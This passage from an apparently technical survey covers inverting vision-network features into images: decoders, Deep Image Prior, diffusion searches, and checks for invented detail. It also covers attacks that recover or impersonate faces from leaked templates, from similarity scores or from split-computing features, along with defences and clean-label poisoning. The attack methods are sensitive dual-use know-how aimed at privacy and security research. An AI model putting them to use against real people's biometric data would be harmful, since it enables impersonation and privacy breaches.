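A decoder or generator that has learned what photographs look like can supply plausible detail that the features do not contain, which is a problem for all the methods in this section. Dosovitskiy and Brox's results on HOG show this. They computed the descriptors from greyscale images, yet the decoder output colour pictures, so the colour came from the training photographs. The decoder often got the sky, sea, grass and trees right, left some regions grey, and occasionally produced the wrong colour. With an averaging decoder, uncertain regions at least tend to come out grey or blurred, a warning that is lost with sharper methods.

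### Sharper decoders

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, added two terms to the pixel error in the decoder's loss. The first is the distance between the output's features and the original image's, as computed by a fixed comparison network. The second rises when a discriminator, a network trained alongside the decoder, can tell the decoder's outputs from photographs.

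They then removed the terms one at a time. Without the discriminator, the images were very noisy. Without the feature term, they were sharp but did not show the objects in the original, because any natural-looking image that roughly fits the blurry prediction satisfies the other two terms.

The table gives image error and then feature error for AlexNet, in per cent of the average distance between two test images.

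| Method | conv5 | fc6 | fc7 | fc8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search with smoothness penalty | 71 / 19 | 80 / 19 | 82 / 16 | 84 / 9 |
| 2015 decoder | 35 / – | 51 / – | 56 / – | 58 / – |
| Decoder with all three terms | 43 / 37 | 55 / 48 | 61 / 45 | 63 / 29 |

For comparison, the average of all test images would have an image error of roughly 71%, because its distance from a typical photograph is about $1/\sqrt{2}$ of the distance between two photographs. The gradient search matches the features best, but its image error is no lower than this at any of the four layers. A larger decoder trained on pixel error alone matches the image better but the features worse, with an image error of 46% and a feature error of 79% at fc6.

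Dosovitskiy and Brox describe the two methods as different kinds of inverse. The search looks for an image $g(t)$ with $f(g(t)) \approx t$, while the decoder is trained so that $g(f(x)) \approx x$. They did not solve the problem of getting several different images from one feature vector. Feeding random noise to the decoder doesn't help, because the training data contain only one image per vector and the loss doesn't reward variety.

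### Inverting a transformer in pieces

Training a separate decoder for every layer takes a lot of compute for large networks. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues, 2024) divides the extractor into stages and trains one small inverse module per stage, which predicts the stage's input from its output. Running the modules in reverse order reconstructs the image. For a network with $p$ parameters in $n$ equal stages, separate decoders that mirror the network need $(n+1)p/2$ parameters, while the modules need $p$. For DETR, an object detector that puts a transformer on top of a ResNet-50, the modules reduced the count from 358 million parameters to 96 million.

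Full decoders, which are trained to map features directly to pixels, usually had a higher PSNR than the modules. At the last stage of Swin, a transformer that works at several resolutions, the full decoder scored 18.2 decibels and the modules 16.0. But classification accuracy on the reconstructions was 17% for the full decoder and 46% for the modules. Rathjens and colleagues explain that a full decoder fills in missing information with the grey, shapeless average of the dataset, whereas each module has to fill it in with plausible features for the next module. On the plain vision transformer, which discards much less information, the full decoder scored 22.2 decibels and the modules 20.2, and both reached 60% accuracy.

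Filling in plausible detail also has a drawback, because it can hide missing information. Rathjens and colleagues replaced a fifth of DETR's tokens (the vectors a transformer processes for each image region) with noise. The reconstructions became slightly blurrier but did not show which regions had lost their data. When they replaced the final module with one that handled each region separately, the damaged patches became visible. The standard module had evidently been filling them in from their surroundings.

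In other reconstructions, a suit appeared on a person wearing a tie, and a dark shape like a second person appeared beside a horse. Rathjens and colleagues suggest that DETR has learned which objects occur together. But the inverse modules were trained on the same kind of photographs, so they could have learned this too. The modules probably added the dark shape, since it appeared only when the input was reduced to boxes and single class labels, not in reconstructions from earlier stages.

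### Deep Image Prior

*Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) inverted features using a generator that had not been trained on any images.

1. Build a convolutional generator $g_\theta$ with random weights $\theta$, about two million of them in the standard version.
2. Draw an array of random noise $z$ and keep it fixed.
3. Compute the image $g_\theta(z)$, run it through the extractor, and measure $\lVert f(g_\theta(z)) - t \rVert^2$.
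4. Carry the gradient back through the extractor to the image, and on through the generator to its weights. Change only the generator's weights.
5. Repeat for a limited number of steps and output $g_\theta(z)$.

The generator has enough weights to produce almost any image, including pure noise, but it favours natural images because gradient descent reaches them sooner. Ulyanov and colleagues fitted the generator to a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels scrambled, and pure noise. It fitted the first two much faster than the others, so stopping early is essential. When they fitted a picture damaged by JPEG compression, the blocky artefacts were gone after 2,400 steps but had returned by step 50,000.

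On AlexNet, the reconstructions were much clearer than those made with the smoothness penalty, especially at fc6 and fc7. Ulyanov and colleagues compared the methods by eye and considered these reconstructions at least as natural as those of the 2015 decoder. But the method is slow, taking several minutes per image on a graphics processor.

The generator's structure favours continuous surfaces and repeated textures because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image. It contains no information about dogs or faces, and Ulyanov and colleagues did not expect it to fill a large hole in a face. A recognisable beak in one of these reconstructions is therefore evidence about the features, as it was with the smoothness penalty.

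Even so, the generator removes noise by itself, which matters in experiments on noisy targets. Onoo and colleagues, who use Deep Image Prior in their inversions, ran a control in which they removed the extractor and treated the pixels themselves as features, so any noise removal had to come from the generator.

### Searching a trained generator

With a trained generator $G$, the weights stay fixed and the search adjusts the input instead:

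$$\min_z \lVert f(G(z)) - t \rVert^2.$$

*Algorithmic Guarantees for Inverse Imaging with Untrained Network Priors* (2019) compares searching over $z$ in a trained generator with the untrained case, where $z$ is fixed and the weights vary. With a trained generator, every candidate looks roughly like the training images. If the generator cannot produce the original image, no $z$ will recover it exactly.

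Diffusion models are the strongest generators for this purpose. A diffusion model is a network trained to predict the noise in a noisy image. It makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of the noise at a time. A *latent* diffusion model does this in a compressed representation, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

One way to use such a model is to guide it by the feature loss at each sampling step. Let $x_s$ be the noisy image at step $s$, $\epsilon(x_s)$ the predicted noise, and $\bar\alpha_s$ the share of the original signal's variance that remains. The model's current estimate of the clean image is

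$$\hat x = \frac{x_s - \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_s}\;\epsilon(x_s)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}}.$$

The method runs $\hat x$ through the extractor, computes the gradient of $\lVert f(\hat x) - t \rVert^2$ with respect to $x_s$, and moves the next noisy image a small step against this gradient. The diffusion model makes the image look more natural, while the gradient steps bring its features closer to the target. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) uses guided latent diffusion to reconstruct images from deep layers of large vision models, and reports clearly better results than earlier attacks.

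Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, instead treat the whole sampling process as the generator $G$ and optimise its starting noise. Each iteration runs 20 sampling steps, decodes the result, computes its features, and backpropagates the gradient to the starting noise. They rescale the noise to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 each time, because the diffusion model works properly only on inputs like those it was trained on. With 1,500 iterations, one inversion needs 30,000 denoising steps.

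They compared this with a search over pixels and a search that uses only the diffusion model's decoder, without the denoising. The table gives PSNR in decibels, then SSIM, averaged over 100 ImageNet images.

| Target features | Pixel search | Decoder only | Full diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, layer 4 | 29.3 / 0.87 | 35.2 / 0.93 | 41.0 / 0.97 |
| ResNet-18, layer 8 | 14.6 / 0.58 | 32.6 / 0.90 | 36.3 / 0.94 |
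| ResNet-18, layer 12 | 9.5 / 0.13 | 18.6 / 0.72 | 29.1 / 0.86 |
| ResNet-50, layer 12 | 28.9 / 0.85 | 35.4 / 0.92 | 40.2 / 0.96 |
| ResNet-50, layer 24 | 15.3 / 0.62 | 33.0 / 0.88 | 37.0 / 0.95 |
| ResNet-50, layer 36 | 8.0 / 0.09 | 18.3 / 0.70 | 29.9 / 0.88 |
| ViT-base, layer 3 | 28.5 / 0.87 | 36.8 / 0.93 | 42.6 / 0.98 |
| ViT-base, layer 4 | 17.6 / 0.66 | 33.1 / 0.90 | 38.9 / 0.94 |
| ViT-base, layer 5 | 9.4 / 0.11 | 19.9 / 0.75 | 32.5 / 0.91 |

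The pixel search is a weak baseline because its objective, as printed, has no smoothness penalty. The paper's PSNR formula also omits the usual square, so its PSNR values may not be comparable with those in other papers, but the SSIM values show the same pattern.

The diffusion model is unlikely to have invented the detail in its reconstruction from layer 36 of ResNet-50, because invented detail would look realistic but would not match the original this closely. Layer 36 is in the third stage, which outputs more numbers than the image contains, so it has room for the information. The pixel search therefore probably failed at that layer mostly because it could not find the image, rather than because the features had lost it.

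At layer 48, near the end of the network, the diffusion search failed too, with a PSNR of 5.2 decibels and an SSIM of 0.03. A mid-grey picture would have had a higher PSNR, since by the standard formula it scores at least 6 decibels against any image. Zhang and colleagues then gave the diffusion model a short text prompt. For pictures with simple backgrounds, the prompts "blue sky", "a piece of grassland" and "snow" raised the scores to 14.9 decibels and 0.54. Much of this gain could come from the prompt, which describes what fills most of the picture. Scoring images made from the prompt alone would show how much the features added.

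A more specific prompt, about a yellow pickup by a road, made one reconstruction worse. Zhang and colleagues advise an attacker with several candidate descriptions to try them all and keep the best result, in practice the one with the best feature match.

The final output of CLIP's image encoder was easier to invert than the last layers of the classifiers. The diffusion search reached 13.2 decibels and an SSIM of 0.50 without a prompt, compared with 5.8 decibels and 0.11 for the pixel search. A black-box version trains a network on 4,096 images and their features to predict the starting noise. It scored 23.9 decibels at layer 36 of ResNet-50, 6 decibels below the white-box search.

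### Diffusion models that take features as input

A diffusion model can also learn to take features as input, which avoids the search. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) freezes a pretrained diffusion model and trains a copy of some of its blocks. The copy receives the extractor's last feature map before pooling and adds its outputs to those of the frozen model. The added connections start at zero, so training begins from the unchanged diffusion model. The text prompt specifies only a high-quality image. Training takes 45 to 60 hours per extractor on two graphics processors.

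To check the results, they ran 10,000 reconstructions back through the extractor. They compared the feature maps position by position and counted how often the extractor's top class for the original image was among its top five for the reconstruction. They also trained versions that received only the feature map averaged over all positions.

| Extractor | Cosine, full map | Cosine, averaged | Class match, full map | Class match, averaged |
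|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 87% | 47% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 0.18 | 94% | 42% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 95% | 47% |

The cosine comparison puts the averaged versions at a disadvantage because it tests positional information that they never received. When Neukirch and colleagues gave the original diffusion model only a class name, ResNet-50 put that class in its top five 89% of the time, so the class match for ResNet-50 requires no information beyond the class. For ResNet-50, the cosine of 0.40 and the example pictures are better evidence. The layout in those pictures is usually right, but colours and textures often differ. Reconstructions from the two newer extractors also kept the colours and many fine details.

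Images made from one extractor's features also worked on the others. On images made from ResNet-50 features, SwinV2's class match was 87%, the same as ResNet-50's. Feature adversaries rarely transfer between networks like this, so these images probably don't depend on patterns that only one network responds to.

Training an image generator can also produce an inverter as a by-product. In *DINO Forcing Flow Models*, Ghosh, Degeorge and colleagues (2026) trained generators to predict the DINOv2 features of the image they are making and use the prediction to guide the next step. (DINOv2 is the predecessor of DINOv3.) In 5% of training cases, the researchers supplied the real features instead. Given a photograph's real features and no class label, the generator reconstructs the photograph.

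The version that works in a compressed representation scored 16.86 decibels and an SSIM of 0.48, and the version that works on pixels scored 14.33 decibels and 0.44. The decibel scores correspond to typical pixel errors of about 14% and 19% of the full range. The generator receives 768 numbers for each of 256 patches, as many as the image contains. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the features provide very good local information. The scores indicate a definite likeness, but they don't measure how much information the features lost, because the training did not aim at accurate reconstruction and sampling can lower the score by up to 3 decibels compared with averaging.

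### Separating the features from the prior

The objection about invented detail has had most attention in brain imaging, where researchers predict image features from brain recordings and pass them to a generator. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) states it in terms of probability. Let $T$ mean that a reconstruction is truthful and $R$ that it looks realistic. Then, by Bayes' rule,

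$$\frac{P(T \mid R)}{P(\bar T \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid T)}{P(R \mid \bar T)} \cdot \frac{P(T)}{P(\bar T)}.$$

When realistic images were hard to make, a false reconstruction almost never looked realistic, so realism was strong evidence that a reconstruction was accurate. A diffusion model makes nearly everything look realistic, so the first fraction on the right is close to 1 and realism is almost no evidence. The same problem appeared on a small scale in 2015, when Dosovitskiy and Brox filled feature vectors with independent random values and their decoder still produced somewhat realistic images.

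**Re-encoding** a decoder's output and comparing the result with the target features can show that the image does not fit them. In 2016, Dosovitskiy and Brox repeated encoding and decoding up to 20 times. Images from the decoder trained with all three loss terms stayed much the same, while those from a decoder trained on pixel error alone soon drifted from the original. The check adds little for a search, which has already minimised the same distance. It also can't detect false detail that the extractor ignores. For example, an image reconstructed from greyscale HOG descriptors could have purple grass and still match perfectly if the brightness was right.

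Another check is to draw several samples for the same target. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021) introduced a diffusion model for this purpose, conditioned on a feature vector. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) uses the same method and treats what the samples share as information in the features and what varies as information missing from them. As with restarts of a gradient search, agreement is weaker evidence than variation, because a generator trained on photographs might make the grass green in every sample even if the features don't encode its color. Variation can also mislead if the generator hasn't learned to use some of the features.

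Neukirch and colleagues use samples in a more controlled way. They reduce one component of the feature map to a quarter of its strength, then generate images from the original and altered maps with the same random noise. They do this five times and take the median difference. Using the same noise ensures that differences between the images come from the change in the features, although the diffusion model still determines how that change is depicted.

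As a control, experimenters can give the generator scrambled features, or features from a different image, and score the result against the original. This measures what the prior achieves without the right features. *BrainBits* (2024) found that a random baseline from the generator alone scores far higher than most people would expect. It also recommends computing a ceiling, the score with perfectly predicted features, which was surprisingly low on some measures. The control also needs the same selection procedure as the real test. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) reports that researchers have obtained convincing reconstructions from randomised brain data by sampling repeatedly and keeping the best.

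If a reconstruction matches its real target better than it matches shuffled targets, the features contribute something, but that could be just the class. When the real target is a beagle and most of the others are not dogs, any picture of a beagle will match the real target better. Shuffling within a class is a stricter test, because knowing the class then gives no advantage.

One can also change the prior and keep the target. *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance* (2026) searched the inputs of a diffusion model trained only on bedrooms for one whose output fitted measurements of a face. The early images had the straight edges and boxes of a bedroom, but these gradually gave way to a face, which must have come from the measurements. This worked when the measurements were informative, so it may well fail for a network's narrowest layers. Comparing two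 generators trained on ordinary photographs would be a poor test, since both could add the same green grass. Deep Image Prior is a better choice for the second prior because it has no training images.

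## Recovering private images from stored or transmitted features, from 2016

Face recognition systems usually store a feature vector for each person instead of a photograph, partly for legal reasons. Shen, Gan and Xia (2026), in *LBFTI*, cite the European Union's rule that organisations may hold only the personal data they need, and a Chinese rule against storing raw face images unless the law requires it or the person separately consents. How much privacy storing a vector provides depends on what an attacker can recover from it.

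### What the attacker holds

| Setting | What the attacker has | What a success reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition database | A leaked feature vector, and usually a copy of the extractor to query | Identity, in the sense of an image that the system accepts as that person, and sometimes a likeness |
| Face recognition service | Only similarity scores for images the attacker submits | An image that the system accepts, often without a likeness |
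| Image search | A stored vector from a general-purpose extractor | Some of the picture's content, but rarely who is in it |
| Split computing | The features that a device sends to a server | A close copy of the image if the features come from early layers |
| Classifier trained on frozen features | The classifier's weights and the extractor | The approximate appearance of some training images |

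In split computing, a phone or camera runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting features to a server, which runs the rest. The server's operator or an eavesdropper can get these features, although people often regard the arrangement as private because the photograph never leaves the device.

Researchers call the stored feature vector of a face a *template*, and they test reconstructions from templates in two ways. A type-I test compares the reconstruction with the photograph that the template came from. If the test uses the same extractor that produced the template, it only measures whether the features match, and a feature adversary would also pass. A type-II test compares the reconstruction with a different photograph of the same person, so passing it is better evidence that the reconstruction captures the person's identity.

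### Inverting FaceNet

*Inverting face embeddings with convolutional neural networks* (Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2016) inverts FaceNet, a face recognition network that turns a 224-by-224 photograph into 128 numbers. FaceNet is trained to give similar numbers to different photographs of the same person, so the numbers should contain little about pose, expression or background. Searching for an image that matches a given set of numbers, with no other constraint, produces images that look like noise or scattered fragments of faces.

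Their remedy was to add a smoothness penalty and a *guiding image* $x_G$, which shows a different face in the desired pose. With $a(x)$ for the activations at an intermediate layer, the search minimises

$$d(f(x), t) + w_G \lVert a(x) - a(x_G) \rVert + w_V R_V(x),$$

where $d$ is either the squared distance or the negative dot product. Starting from the guiding image instead of noise often gave better and more stable results.

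The guiding image supplies the pose, expression and background, but it can also contribute facial features. If $w_G$ is too small, the result is fragmented, and if it is too large, the result is almost indistinguishable from the guide. When the guide and the target differed in gender or nationality, the reconstruction sometimes looked like the guide with a few of the target's features. Zhmoginov and Sandler suggest trying several guides and keeping the result with the best feature match.

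However, a closer feature match did not always mean a closer likeness. A stronger smoothness penalty made the faces more recognisable but moved their features further from the target. The demonstrations also used famous people, whom readers could recognise from a few characteristic details, and none used strangers' faces.

Zhmoginov and Sandler then used the same loss to train a decoder that produces an image in a single pass. On 100 target vectors, the average cosine similarity between the output's features and the target was 0.75 for the smallest decoder and 0.83 for the largest. Two real photographs of the same person typically score about 0.6. This comparison makes the decoder look better than it is, because it was both trained and scored with FaceNet. The pixel search matched the features even more closely, but its images looked worse.

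### Recognition rates for reconstructed faces

Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, measured how often a recognition system would accept face images reconstructed from templates. They assumed an attacker who has a leaked template and black-box access to the extractor, perhaps from buying the vendor's software, but no photograph of the target. The attacker trains a decoder on public and computer-generated faces and gets fewer than five attempts to log in.

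The rates below use thresholds at which the system wrongly accepts 0.1% of pairs of different people. LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild) is a collection of 13,233 varied photographs of 5,749 people, and FRGC v2.0 is another face benchmark. ArcFace and ElasticFace are newer face extractors whose templates contain 512 numbers.

| Attack | Template from | Tested on | Photographs | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
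| Mai and colleagues | FaceNet | FaceNet | LFW | 95.2% | 58.1% |
| Mai and colleagues | FaceNet | FaceNet | FRGC v2.0 | 73.8% | 38.4% |
| Shen and colleagues | ArcFace | ArcFace | LFW | 99.9% | 95.1% |
| Shen and colleagues | ArcFace | ElasticFace | LFW | 99.4% | 94.1% |

The last row is the most informative because that decoder was trained without ElasticFace. Three earlier methods reached type-II rates of only 35% to 63% in the same test, so their reconstructions depended much more on the particular extractor.

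Shen and colleagues use separate small generators for the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin. A larger network combines their outputs and adds the hair and background. It also receives its own copy of the template, and removing that copy cut the type-II rate on ArcFace from 95.1% to 14.4%. In a survey, 85% of participants judged these reconstructions closer to the original faces than those from the earlier methods, although this doesn't show how many people would recognise the person.

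The paper describes the attack as black-box, but one of its training losses compares the reconstruction's template with the original template. Minimising that loss by backpropagation requires an extractor's gradients, and judging by the paper's tables, that extractor seems to have been the target itself. An attacker without the target's gradients would need a substitute extractor and might do less well.

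On AgeDB, where photographs of the same person can be many years apart, the type-II rate was only 33%, though still higher than the best earlier method's 24%. Ageing also makes pairs of real photographs harder to match, so worse reconstructions do not fully explain the lower rate.

### Attacking with scores alone

An attacker may not need a template. In *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026), the attacker submits 100 chosen faces to a recognition service and records the service's similarity score between each face and the enrolled person.

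The attacker also has a public extractor, which stands in for the service's own. Let $x_i$ be the public extractor's template for the $i$-th submitted face and $y$ its unknown template for the target, all scaled to length one. If the two extractors measure similarity in roughly the same way, each score $s_i$ gives an approximate linear equation, $s_i \approx x_i \cdot y$. The attacker solves these equations for $y$, then uses a decoder trained for the public extractor to turn the solution into an image.

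A hundred equations cannot determine 512 unknowns, so the solution contains only the part of $y$ that lies in the span of the submitted faces' templates. That part is enough if the attacker picks faces along the directions in which templates vary most. With exact scores and a perfect decoder, the partial template had an average cosine similarity of 0.64 to the true one, and over 97% of targets passed a threshold that wrongly accepts one pair in a million.

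Real scores and decoders add errors, which Kim and colleagues reduced by correcting for differences between the two extractors and building a better decoder. Amazon's Rekognition service accepted 92.8% of their reconstructions from LFW faces at a confidence threshold of 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement. When they reproduced an earlier 100-query attack, 0.33% passed. With the new equations but an older decoder, the rate was 56.1%.

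These are type-I tests, and the images are submitted digitally instead of shown to a camera. The faces look unlike the people they impersonate, so the attacker gains access to an account without learning what its owner looks like. A human checking the picture might well notice the mismatch.

### Vectors from image search

Companies also store vectors from extractors not trained to recognise faces. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) tested four of these on photographs of people: CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and SSCD, a network for detecting copied images. George and colleagues work at Persona, an identity verification company.

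They ran four kinds of inversion attack and checked the results with separate face recognition networks. Between 67% and 100% of reconstructions from ArcFace vectors passed, depending on the attack. For the four general-purpose extractors, the rates were near zero or a few per cent. The threshold was lenient, set where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common, so a few per cent could be no better than submitting random faces. This also makes the ArcFace figures less impressive than type-I rates at a threshold of 0.1%.

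CLIP vectors contain some information about identity. With a trained linear comparison that wrongly accepts one pair in 10,000, CLIP matched 16% to 20% of same-person pairs on one dataset, while ArcFace matched 94%. So someone with a photograph of a person could sometimes find other pictures of them in a leaked CLIP database, even though inverting the vectors would not produce a usable face. These tests also don't cover the rest of the picture, which diffusion searches have partly recovered from CLIP's output.

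### FIA-Flow and split computing

*What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIA-Flow, a black-box attack on split computing. Training it takes at most 4,096 images paired with their features, or 0.32% of the ImageNet training set. An attacker could collect these pairs by running the same app on other photographs. Once trained, FIA-Flow inverts new features in one pass.

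It works in the compressed representation of a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that encodes an image as a smaller array, called the latent, and decodes that array back into an image.

1. *Alignment.* A network maps the features to a latent $z_s$. Its training brings $z_s$ close to $z_x$, the encoding of the true image, and also compares the decoded picture with the original. The result has roughly the right layout but is blurred.
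2. *Refinement.* An adapted copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 learns to correct the latent. During training it sees points on the straight line $z_\tau = \tau z_x + (1-\tau) z_s$ and predicts the direction of travel, $z_x - z_s$. For an attack, it takes one full step, $\hat z = z_s + v(z_s, 0)$, and the autoencoder decodes $\hat z$ into an image.

If squared error were the only training loss, one full step would produce an average latent, the counterpart of the expected pre-image. Ren and colleagues also train the refinement with LPIPS, which penalises blur.

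They tested the attack on 1,000 images, using features from four depths of ResNet-50. "Correct class" is the share of reconstructions that a ResNet-50 classifier assigns to the original image's true class. "Same object" is the share for which a vision-language model's descriptions of the reconstruction and the original name the same main object.

| Features from | Numbers sent | PSNR | Correct class | Same object |
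|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 802,816 | 30.0 dB | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| Stage 2 | 401,408 | 29.7 dB | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| Stage 3 | 200,704 | 26.3 dB | 69.8% | 63.4% |
| Stage 4 | 100,352 | 20.3 dB | 36.8% | 18.0% |

Most of the loss occurs between the third and fourth stages. Reconstructions from the first two stages closely match the photograph, but those from the fourth often don't show what it depicts.

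At stage 4, refinement left the PSNR almost unchanged (20.4 decibels before and 20.3 after) but raised the share of correct classes from 4.4% to 36.8%. The refinement network's only input is $z_s$, so the class information must already have been in $z_s$, although the blurred picture did not show it. The size of the gain is less certain, because the judge has the same architecture as the network under attack and may respond to the same patterns. The language model's figure rose less, from 6.3% to 18.0%. Taking ten refinement steps instead of one raised it further, to 38.3%, while the PSNR fell to 19.2 decibels.

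The attack on stage 4 still reached 19.0 decibels and 27.7% correct classes with only 128 training pairs, so an attacker doesn't need to collect much data.

### Training images from a classifier's weights

Many people build a classifier by running their images through a frozen feature extractor and training a small network on the resulting vectors. Publishing the small network can expose some of the training images, even if the images and their features are kept private. In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) recovered recognisable versions of some training images from such networks.

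The first step recovers feature vectors from the weights. Let $\phi(u; \theta)$ be the classifier's output for the feature vector $u$, with weights $\theta$, and let the two classes have labels $y_i = \pm 1$. For a certain family of networks, theory predicts that long training with gradient descent leads towards weights that satisfy

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta\, \phi(u_i; \theta), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

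The weights $\theta$ are then a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training example, and only the examples nearest the boundary between the classes contribute. The attacker, who knows $\theta$, starts with random vectors $u_i$ and coefficients $\lambda_i$ and adjusts both until the weighted sum of gradients matches $\theta$.

A classifier with a single linear layer shows why the attack needs a fairly large network. Its output is $\theta \cdot u$ and its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $u$, so the equation becomes $\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i u_i$. With 768 features, this gives 768 equations for 100 unknown vectors of 768 numbers each, and countless sets of vectors satisfy them. The networks that Oz and colleagues attacked have a hidden layer of 500 units and thus about 384,000 weights, which give about 384,000 equations for 76,800 unknown feature values.

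The second step is ordinary feature inversion, with Deep Image Prior and the recovered vector as the target. The recovered vectors often have the wrong length, so the search maximises cosine similarity instead of minimising squared distance. Deep Image Prior worked poorly for CLIP, so the second step there used a diffusion generator that takes CLIP vectors as input. Even as the match got worse, the generator's pictures looked natural and often showed the right class.

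Each inversion took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, and the first step produced at least 25,000 candidates, so inverting them all would have taken some 520 days. In the main experiments, Oz and colleagues chose which candidates to invert by comparing them with the real training vectors, which an attacker would not have. They later found that good candidates tend to cluster. Averaging the vectors in each of the 45 largest clusters and inverting only those averages also produced images similar to training photographs.

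The main experiments used training sets of 100 images, either of food or of animals and plants. The attack works poorly on linear classifiers and on networks trained without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. DINOv2 was harder to invert than DINO or the standard vision transformer. Some reconstructions looked more like an inversion of the true feature vector than like the original photograph, which suggests that better inversion methods would make the attack stronger.

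### Defences and what they cost

**Noise and training.** Ren and colleagues tested FIA-Flow against two defences at stage 1 of ResNet-50. One adds random noise to the features and uses NoPeek, a training method that reduces the statistical dependence between features and images. The other, DISCO, learns to suppress channels that carry sensitive information. Without a defence, the PSNR was 30.0 decibels and the "same object" rate was 70.1%. These fell to 27.7 decibels and 55.0% with noise and NoPeek, and to 26.8 decibels and 44.8% with DISCO. The attacker did not know how the defences worked, but an attack that learns from pairs of images and features can adapt to a defence without that knowledge. Ren and colleagues do not report how much accuracy the defended networks lost, so it is unclear whether stronger settings would reduce accuracy too much.

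A network's owner can also train it against a decoder, rewarding correct answers from the server and penalising features that the decoder can invert. But an attacker can train a new decoder once the network is finished. A fair test therefore needs a new decoder trained on the final features, since the original decoder's failure only shows that the network resists that particular decoder.

**Deeper or smaller features.** Splitting a network later does not change its final output, but the device must compute more of it. On ResNet-50, FIA-Flow's results worsen substantially only at the end of stage 4, which leaves the server little to do beyond averaging the features and applying one linear layer. Small vectors are not necessarily safe either. FaceNet's 128 numbers are enough to impersonate someone, while DINOv2's larger vectors barely reveal a face, so what the extractor learned to preserve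 matters more than its output size.

George and colleagues instead remove the directions in feature space along which different people's average vectors vary most. On one dataset this cut CLIP's same-person matches from 14.1% to 2.3%, but on another only from 19.8% to 13.0%. They recalibrated the attacker's comparison for the altered vectors. Nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet stayed above 97% of its original level for CLIP and both DINO networks but fell to 85% for SSCD. Inversion rarely produced a matching face before or after the change, so the inversion tests provide little evidence about whether the change protects against inversion.

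**Transformed templates.** PolyProtect replaces groups of five neighbouring template values with a single number,

$$p = c_1 v_1^{e_1} + c_2 v_2^{e_2} + \dots + c_5 v_5^{e_5},$$

with different coefficients and exponents for each person. If the groups don't overlap, 512 values become 103. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, measured the cost as the share of genuine pairs that the system rejects when it wrongly accepts 0.1% of others. For one extractor, the share rose from 0.1% to 0.3% on one dataset and from 1.4% to 1.8% on another, and stayed at 0.3% on a third. This was after scaling the templates to a common range. Without that step, the first figure rose to 53.3%.

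The attacker knows the method and every coefficient and exponent. The equations have infinitely many solutions, but a numerical search can still find one close enough to the original template to impersonate the person. Searching by cosine distance worked better than the Euclidean search used in earlier evaluations, so those evaluations had overstated the protection. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues responded by running the stronger attack on each new template and drawing new coefficients and exponents until the attack failed. This made the templates much harder to invert, but they are chosen to resist one search, and a better search could weaken the protection again.

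Ordinary encryption suits passwords better than faces. Two photographs of the same person give slightly different templates (the stored features), and Mai and colleagues note that standard ciphers turn small differences into completely different outputs. The system must therefore decrypt the template before each comparison, which exposes it and requires a key that someone could steal. Homomorphic encryption allows comparison without decryption and need not reduce accuracy, but Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues rejected it for a humanitarian aid project because it requires heavy computation and safe storage of the key.

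Even perfect encryption of the template does not hide the result of the comparison. Withholding the scores would stop outsiders from using Kim and colleagues' attack, but not employees who can read them. Kim and colleagues also tried the attack on a network designed to judge similarity differently from public extractors. Only 0.13% of reconstructions passed at a threshold of one wrong acceptance in a million, compared with 85% to 89% for two ordinary networks of the same architecture. However, the attack still used the same public extractor, and an attacker who knew of the defence could look for an extractor more similar to the target network.

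*Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) attacks systems that use homomorphic encryption, using either the scores they release or only their yes-or-no answers. It reports that over 98% of the reconstructed faces passed in the easier set-ups. In the hardest set-up, which tested the faces on a system with a different extractor, 24.6% to 80% passed.

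## Poisoned training images built to match a target vector, from 2018

A feature adversary fools a system that is already trained. In data poisoning, an attacker instead adds altered images to the training data so that the trained system misclassifies an unaltered picture. This suits attackers who can't alter the input at test time, such as someone whose face a guard photographs at an entrance. In *clean-label* poisoning, each altered image still visibly matches its label, so the attacker can post the images online, wait for someone to collect them, and let honest people label them correctly.

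### Why a frozen extractor invites the attack

A small classifier trained on a frozen extractor receives only the extractor's features, not the pixels. If an altered picture of a dog has the features of a fish, the classifier receives fish-like features with the label "dog", and training moves its boundary to fit them.

Suppose the extractor outputs two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The training set has two fish images, with features (0, 0) and (0, 1), and two dog images, with features (4, 0) and (4, 1). A linear classifier that leaves the widest gap between the classes puts its boundary at $z_1 = 2$. A new fish image with features (1, 3) falls on the fish side.

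The attacker now adds a picture of a dog whose features are also (1, 3). The boundary with the widest gap is then $z_1 + z_2 = 2.5$, rotated 45 degrees from the previous one. All five training images are on the correct side, so nothing looks wrong, but the new fish is on the dog side.

### Poison Frogs

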